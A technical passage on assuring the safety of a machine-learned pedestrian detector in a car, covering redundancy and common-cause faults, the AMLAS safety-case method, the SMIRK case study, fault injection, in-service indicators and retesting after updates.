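Even a small share of faults with a common cause can make both channels fail more often than all independent faults do. Suppose two channels each have 400 FIT of harmful faults. If the faults are independent, the chance that both channels fail during the same one-hour trip is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹³, or 0.00016 FIT. If 2% of the faults affect both channels, they add 8 FIT, 50,000 times as much. A shared power supply, clock, cooling system or camera can easily cause such faults, as can a software update installed on both channels.

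Running two copies of the same network on separate chips is a good way to reveal hardware faults, but if the network fails to detect a pedestrian in a dark coat, both copies will miss that pedestrian. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* states more generally that simple duplication cannot prevent systematic failures.

**Two different networks** may catch some of each other's model errors, but they can disagree when nothing is broken. Suppose each misses a pedestrian in 3% of frames, independently of the other. They then disagree in

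2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 5.8%

of frames, or more than once per second at 20 frames per second. Treating every disagreement as a hardware fault would make the car unusable.

The error rates also depend on how the car combines the two networks' results. If it accepts a pedestrian detected by either network, it misses 0.09% of pedestrian frames but also accepts both networks' false detections. If it requires both networks to agree, it accepts fewer false detections but misses 5.9% of pedestrian frames.

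The misses are unlikely to be independent, because two networks trained on similar pictures tend to miss the same people. If half of each network's misses are shared, accepting either detection still leaves a miss rate of 1.5%, about 17 times the figure for independent networks. Using radar or lidar for the second detector makes shared misses less likely because the two detectors no longer both rely on a camera. The car still needs exact hardware checks within each channel to distinguish a damaged chip from an ordinary disagreement.

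## Building the safety case and keeping it valid in service

An engineer who has chosen checks, responses and redundancy for the example car still has to convince a reviewer that they are sufficient, usually with a safety case. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) set out the first version, and Paterson and colleagues published a revised one in 2025.

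### The six stages of AMLAS

A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. AMLAS supplies a template for every stage, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to diagram claims, evidence, context and assumptions. Engineers fill in the templates for their own system.

The table illustrates the stages with SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian braking system, for which Borg and colleagues followed the 2021 method.

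| Stage | What engineers must show | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Which of the vehicle's safety requirements apply to the learned component | Prevent missed pedestrians and ghost braking |
| 2. Requirements | How these become measurable targets for the model | Miss the pedestrian in at most 7% of images within 50 m |
| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 m |
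| 4. Learning | That the type of model and the training suit the task | A log of why the team chose a small YOLO network |
| 5. Verification | That the model meets its targets on data nobody used to develop it | 3.2% missed within 50 m, measured by a separate team |
| 6. Deployment | That the component still meets its requirements inside the vehicle | No collision in 23 of 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians |

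In the other two scenarios, SMIRK braked at the first possible moment, but the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m ahead of the car.

Engineers often return to an earlier stage. If verification shows the model fails in fog, for instance, they may collect more data or change a requirement. AMLAS takes the vehicle's safety requirements as given and does not determine how much risk is acceptable. The safety case for the whole vehicle must justify those requirements.

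The first five stages concern a model that runs as designed, so runtime faults enter the argument mainly at the sixth.

### The deployment stage in 2021 and 2025

In the 2021 version, engineers predict which erroneous inputs and outputs could occur and record them in an erroneous behaviour log. They must then support the claims that the system monitors this behaviour well enough to detect anything that could violate a safety requirement (G6.8) and that it responds acceptably (G6.9), for example through redundancy or by continuing safely with reduced performance.

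Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a detector that finds pedestrians in only 80% of frames. The system compensates by taking the majority result from several successive frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority is right 94% of the time. Voting works for scattered errors, but it fails if a corrupted weight hides the pedestrian in every frame.

The log can also easily be left incomplete. Hawkins and colleagues base the log's predictions on internal testing and verification, which normally use an intact model on sound hardware. A log compiled only from these sources lists model errors but omits flipped bits, so engineers must add the results of fault injection.

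The 2025 version starts from a log of deployment assumptions, which covers the hardware, the sensors, the software libraries and the inputs that the model is likely to receive. Three claims replace the earlier structure:

- **G6.2:** Differences between the actual platform and the assumed one do not compromise the safety requirements.
- **G6.3:** Integration tests show that the deployed component is good enough.
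- **G6.4:** A process that continues throughout the system's life manages any violated assumption acceptably.

A flipped bit can violate the assumption that the car runs the same weights that engineers verified. Treating the fault as a violated assumption helps only if the safety case states that assumption, which is easy to leave out because it seems obvious.

Paterson and colleagues distinguish online from offline monitoring. Online monitoring compares the component's performance with its requirements during use and may switch to another component or operating mode. Offline monitoring looks for changes that make the requirements themselves unsuitable. In a medical application of AMLAS, using a prostate cancer diagnosis system revealed hazards that the original analysis had missed, including a correct diagnosis accompanied by a tissue map with too few markings.

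The 2021 version is more useful for runtime faults because it requires separate evidence for detection and response, while the 2025 version handles changes of chip, compiler and library better. A safety case for the example car should therefore combine them. It should also name the version it cites, because some labels have changed meaning. G6.3 concerned safe operation in 2021 but concerns integration testing in 2025, and document DD was the erroneous behaviour log but is now the assumptions log.

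### Where published examples stop

The BSI guide by Hawkins assumes that other work covers hardware and platform faults, and its safety argument ends with verification of the model, so it does not cover deployment or operation. It does mention that pre-processing software could reject images with too much noise or dead pixels, and that a rejection could put the vehicle into a safe state. A company would still have to show that this mechanism rejects the right images and responds in time.

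*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* shows what such an assumption can hide, using the example of a system that warns taxiing pilots when they approach a "no entry" sign. The system examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. The network is allowed to miss the sign in at most 10% of images, and the system is allowed to fail to confirm it in at most 0.02% of taxi operations.

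If misses are independent, the probability of seven or more misses in 12 images is

Σ C(12, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result is 0.005%, well within the limit. Now suppose that a data fault destroys two of the images. The network must detect the sign in six of the remaining ten, and the probability of failure rises to 0.16%, eight times the limit. The network is as accurate as before, but the calculation assumed a working camera and uncorrupted images.

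The paper acknowledges that successive images are not independent. It uses the formula only to set the requirements and calls for verification with real image sequences.

In SMIRK's safety case, Borg and colleagues describe no test with a hardware, memory or sensor fault. One of their data requirements calls for images that reflect "identified system failure modes", but the scenarios they describe vary only the pedestrian or object, its movement and its position. SMIRK's erroneous behaviour log lists hidden pedestrians, distant children and unreliable anomaly detection at close range, which are all weaknesses of the trained models.

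The safety case relies on the network that compares suspected pedestrians with the training data for monitoring and response. If that network finds an anomaly, SMIRK leaves control to the driver instead of braking. This is a reasonable defence against ghost braking, but a poor response when the anomaly is a damaged image of a real pedestrian.

SMIRK also treats an object as an anomaly permanently after rejecting it once. A 50 ms burst of image noise could therefore disable braking for a pedestrian during the whole approach. This would happen if the detector still recognised the pedestrian in the noisy frame but the second network rejected the image. Borg and colleagues did not test this case, but injecting noise into a single frame would be a simple way to do so.

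### An argument for the example car

The argument below covers the missing part. Its main claim is that, within the car's operational design domain, runtime faults between the camera and the brake request do not create an unacceptable risk of missed pedestrians or false braking. Four narrower claims support this claim.

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| **Identification:** Engineers have found every plausible kind of runtime fault that could cause either hazard. | Failure analysis of each part, fault patterns from the chip supplier, software bug records, recalls and field data |
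| **Detection:** Safety mechanisms detect or control enough of these faults. | Injection of each fault pattern into the released system, measured failure rates and a calculation of the residual rate |
| **Response:** The car responds before a collision becomes unavoidable, and the response creates no greater danger. | Measured times for detection, reaction and recovery, and tests with traffic behind the car |
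| **Independence:** No single cause is likely to disable both a function and its protection. | Analysis of shared power, clocks, memory, cooling and software, and fault injection into shared parts |

With the ratings assumed earlier, "enough" in the detection claim means less than 10 FIT for false braking and less than 100 FIT for missed pedestrians. These limits apply only to random hardware faults. For software, the evidence is careful development and tests with crashes, delays and corrupted messages.

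The claims work together to cover a fault such as a flipped bit in a weight. The failure analysis identifies the fault, and error-correcting memory repairs most single flips, which leaves a residual rate of 4 FIT under the earlier assumptions. If the memory reports two flipped bits, which it cannot repair, the software reloads the weights in about 50 ms from a copy in separate memory.

The response claim fails in one situation, when a pedestrian first becomes visible at 20 m during the reload and the car hits that person at about 9 km/h. Engineers can add a second detector that is already running, or argue that the coincidence is rare enough to accept. If they argue that it is rare, a reviewer should check the hazard rating, which treated the driving situation as common (E4). If the safety case defines the situation broadly in one place and narrowly in another, the engineers must justify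 the difference.

#### Links to the model-performance argument

The runtime argument and the model-performance argument depend on each other. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* describes earlier work on pedestrian detection that treats this kind of dependence as a contract, in which a component guarantees its performance if its inputs meet stated conditions. For the example car, each assumption in one argument needs a supporting claim in the other.

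| Assumption | Where engineers use it | What must support it |
|---|---|---|
| The car runs the verified weights and software versions | Model performance | Version checks at start-up and protected memory |
| Images are intact, current and in the right order | Model performance | Image checks, capture times and message counters |
| Only a stated number of images are missing during an approach | Model performance | Measured loss rates and recovery times |
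| The intact network can confirm a pedestrian from the remaining images | Runtime faults | Model tests with images removed |
| Safety mechanisms rarely change correct results | Runtime faults | Model tests with all mechanisms switched on |

SMIRK's results show why the last row matters. On the verification data, the detector alone missed the pedestrian in 0.18% of images within 50 m. With the anomaly check switched on, the share rose to 3.2%, so testing the detector alone would have understated the misses by a factor of almost 18. The check was still worthwhile, because without it the detector produced too many false detections to meet its requirement.

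### The weakest step

The weakest step in the safety case is the assumption that safety mechanisms detect real faults as well as they detect injected ones. A reviewer would ask which fault patterns the engineers injected and then look for one they left out.

Suppose the car's neural processor has 400 FIT of harmful faults, and tests with single-bit flips give a diagnostic coverage of 99%. The residual rate is 4 FIT. The reviewer points out that faults in a chip's control logic can set whole groups of results to zero, which a check for unusually large values does not notice. If such faults make up 10% of the harmful ones and the mechanisms detect only half of them, the overall coverage is

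0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 50% = 94.1%.

The residual rate is then 23.6 FIT, almost six times the original figure and more than twice the ASIL D limit for the whole car. The engineers' measurements were correct but applied to the wrong mixture of faults.

To answer this objection, the engineers need fault patterns from the chip's designer, separate coverage figures for each pattern, and a calculation of how the result changes if the assumed mix of patterns is wrong. More single-bit tests would not answer it. A mechanism that compares two calculations on separate hardware is easier to defend than a range check because it does not depend on what the wrong value looks like.

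The identification claim has a related problem, since nobody can prove that a list of faults is complete. A reviewer can test the list by asking a second team to produce its own without seeing the first. If the second team finds several important faults that the first missed, both lists are probably missing others.

### SCSC-153B, UL 4600 and independent assessment

AMLAS covers the learned component and relies on other guidance for the rest of the vehicle. One source is the Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network whose working group publishes objectives for autonomous systems under the number SCSC-153B. SCSC (2022) divides them into three levels:

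- **Computation** covers the algorithm with its supporting software and hardware, and mainly concerns preventing faults.
- **Architecture** covers how computations fit into a larger system, and mainly concerns tolerating faults. Sensor health checks belong here.
- **Platform** covers what the whole vehicle should and should not do.

This structure makes it easier to see that a safety case for the example car is incomplete if it has extensive evidence on the training data but nothing under "hardware" or "tolerance". Users must provide evidence for each objective or justify treating it only superficially. SCSC acknowledges that the objectives rest more on theory than on practical experience and are not yet "proven through use".

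UL 4600 is a US standard for judging the safety of autonomous products, including vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case for the whole product and lists topics that the case must address, including faults and how they are handled. It also requires independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show during operation that a claim in the safety case is wrong. These indicators are just as useful for an emergency braking system with an attentive driver, although the standard is not mainly meant for such systems.

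*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes an independent assessment, under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, of a component that estimates how much charge remains in a car's battery. The assessment included fault injection, in which the researchers disturbed the sensor inputs. This is a good model for testing claims about sensor faults. However, such an estimator typically uses a few slowly changing measurements, such as voltage, current and temperature, while a perception system such as a pedestrian detector receives millions of pixel values per frame. Disturbing the inputs also does not test how a component handles corrupted weights or a damaged processor.

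The verification of SMIRK's model was less independent. Engineers from a partner company that had not helped develop the model led the work, but the company belonged to the same research project. This arrangement can expose mistakes in the model tests, but an outside assessor is more likely to question what the project left out, such as hardware tests.

### What to record in service

Engineers can tell a runtime error from a model error afterwards only if the car was already recording the right data when the error occurred. Storing all the video is impractical, but a record of 100 bytes per frame takes only about 7 MB per hour.

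| Record | How often | What it helps to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Times of capture, arrival and result, with a frame counter | Every frame | Late, lost or reordered frames |
| Checksums of the image and the detector's output | Every frame | Frozen images, and outputs that a rerun cannot reproduce |
| Memory errors and their addresses | Every error | A stuck cell, if the same address recurs |
| Temperature, voltage and clock speed | Every second | Intermittent faults |
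| Versions of the model, compiler, software and calibration | Every start | Incompatible components |
| Alarms, responses and their times | Every alarm | Late or unsuitable responses |
| Raw images, outputs and weights | After an alarm or hard braking, and at random | The cause of an error, through a reference run |

Random recordings are necessary because silent data corruption raises no alarm. Suppose a defective chip gives a wrong result in 1% of frames. Engineers who rerun one random frame from that car each day would need 100 days on average to find an error, or about one day if they rerun 100 frames daily. A car with two suitable chips could rerun these frames while parked and send only those with different results, which would avoid uploading about 620 MB of images a day.

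### Indicators that can disprove a claim

Each of the four claims needs an indicator with an expected value. The table uses the earlier assumptions and a fleet of one million cars, each driven for an hour a day.

| Claim | Indicator | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Confirmed faults of a kind missing from the list | None |
| Detection | All bit flips in the weights, corrected or not | 40 per day |
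| Detection | Harmful flips that no mechanism controlled | 1.5 per year |
| Response | Responses that exceeded their time limit | None |
| Independence | Both channels failing on the same trip | Once in 17,000 years, if faults are independent |

The number of bit flips is especially useful because it changes quickly. The fleet should record about 1,200 flips in 30 days, and chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 70. If engineers count 1,500, the assumed failure rate was too low, and they can correct the calculated residual rate from 4 to 5 FIT before anyone is hurt.

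Harmful flips that escape detection are much harder to track. Even if none occurred, it would take about two years of fleet data to show with 95% confidence that their rate is below 4 FIT. That estimate assumes that somebody would notice every event, which is unlikely for silent errors. A low number of reported accidents is therefore weak evidence for the detection claim.

A single joint failure, by contrast, would be strong evidence that the channels are not independent. If 2% of faults had a common cause, as in the earlier example, the fleet would have about three joint failures per year. Engineers should investigate the first one immediately.

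Paterson and colleagues still consider it an open question how to develop monitoring that keeps safety requirements and verification evidence valid throughout a system's life. The company can start from the expected values above, but it must justify the assumption behind each one for its own car.

### What to test again after a change

AMLAS applies the deployment stage to the first release and every update. Which tests engineers must repeat depends on what has changed.

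| Test or analysis | Retrained model | New compiler or library | New chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model verification on the car's hardware | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Output comparison with the previous release | Look for new misses | Explain every difference | Explain every difference |
| Fault injection into the network | Repeat | Repeat if number formats or data layout change | Repeat with the new chip's fault patterns |
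| Activation limits | Recalculate | Check | Check |
| Weight checksums and self-test results | Recalculate | Recalculate | Check |
| Longest processing time | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Failure rates and common causes | Check if memory use changes | Check for shared software | Repeat |

Retraining a network can make an unchanged safety mechanism cause errors. Suppose activations in one layer of the old network never exceeded 4, but correct activations in the new one reach 5. If engineers keep the limit based on the old network, the protection layer changes correct values, and the network may miss pedestrians even when no fault has occurred.

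Verifying a retrained model can require many images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* uses the bound

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where n is the number of independent images, ε the permitted difference between the measured and true error rates, and δ the highest acceptable probability of a larger difference. With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, engineers need 26,393 images. A camera records that many in 22 minutes, but to be independent the images must come from many different scenes. Halving ε quadruples the number. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and other statistical methods may need fewer images if their assumptions hold.

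A new compiler may round differently or reorder calculations, which can change a network's outputs even though the trained weights stay the same. Engineers should run the old and new versions on the same images and explain every difference, even if the average accuracy has not changed. For timing, Hawkins and colleagues require the longest processing time to stay within its limit in each scenario, because an average can hide slow results. SMIRK's network had a median time of 22 ms, but its slowest result took 51.6 ms, which met SMIRK's requirement of 10 frames per second but would miss the example car's 50 ms interval.

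The tests must also cover changes of operating state, including sleep, waking, low voltage and a switch between channels. The software update behind Tesla's 2021 recall caused a problem only after one chip had been asleep, so a test that always begins with a full restart would have missed it.

Releasing an update to a small group of cars first can reveal common software faults. If 1,000 cars each drive for an hour a day for a week without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that failures occur less than once in about 2,300 hours. This test can catch a serious programming mistake, but it provides almost no evidence about hardware targets measured in failures per billion hours.
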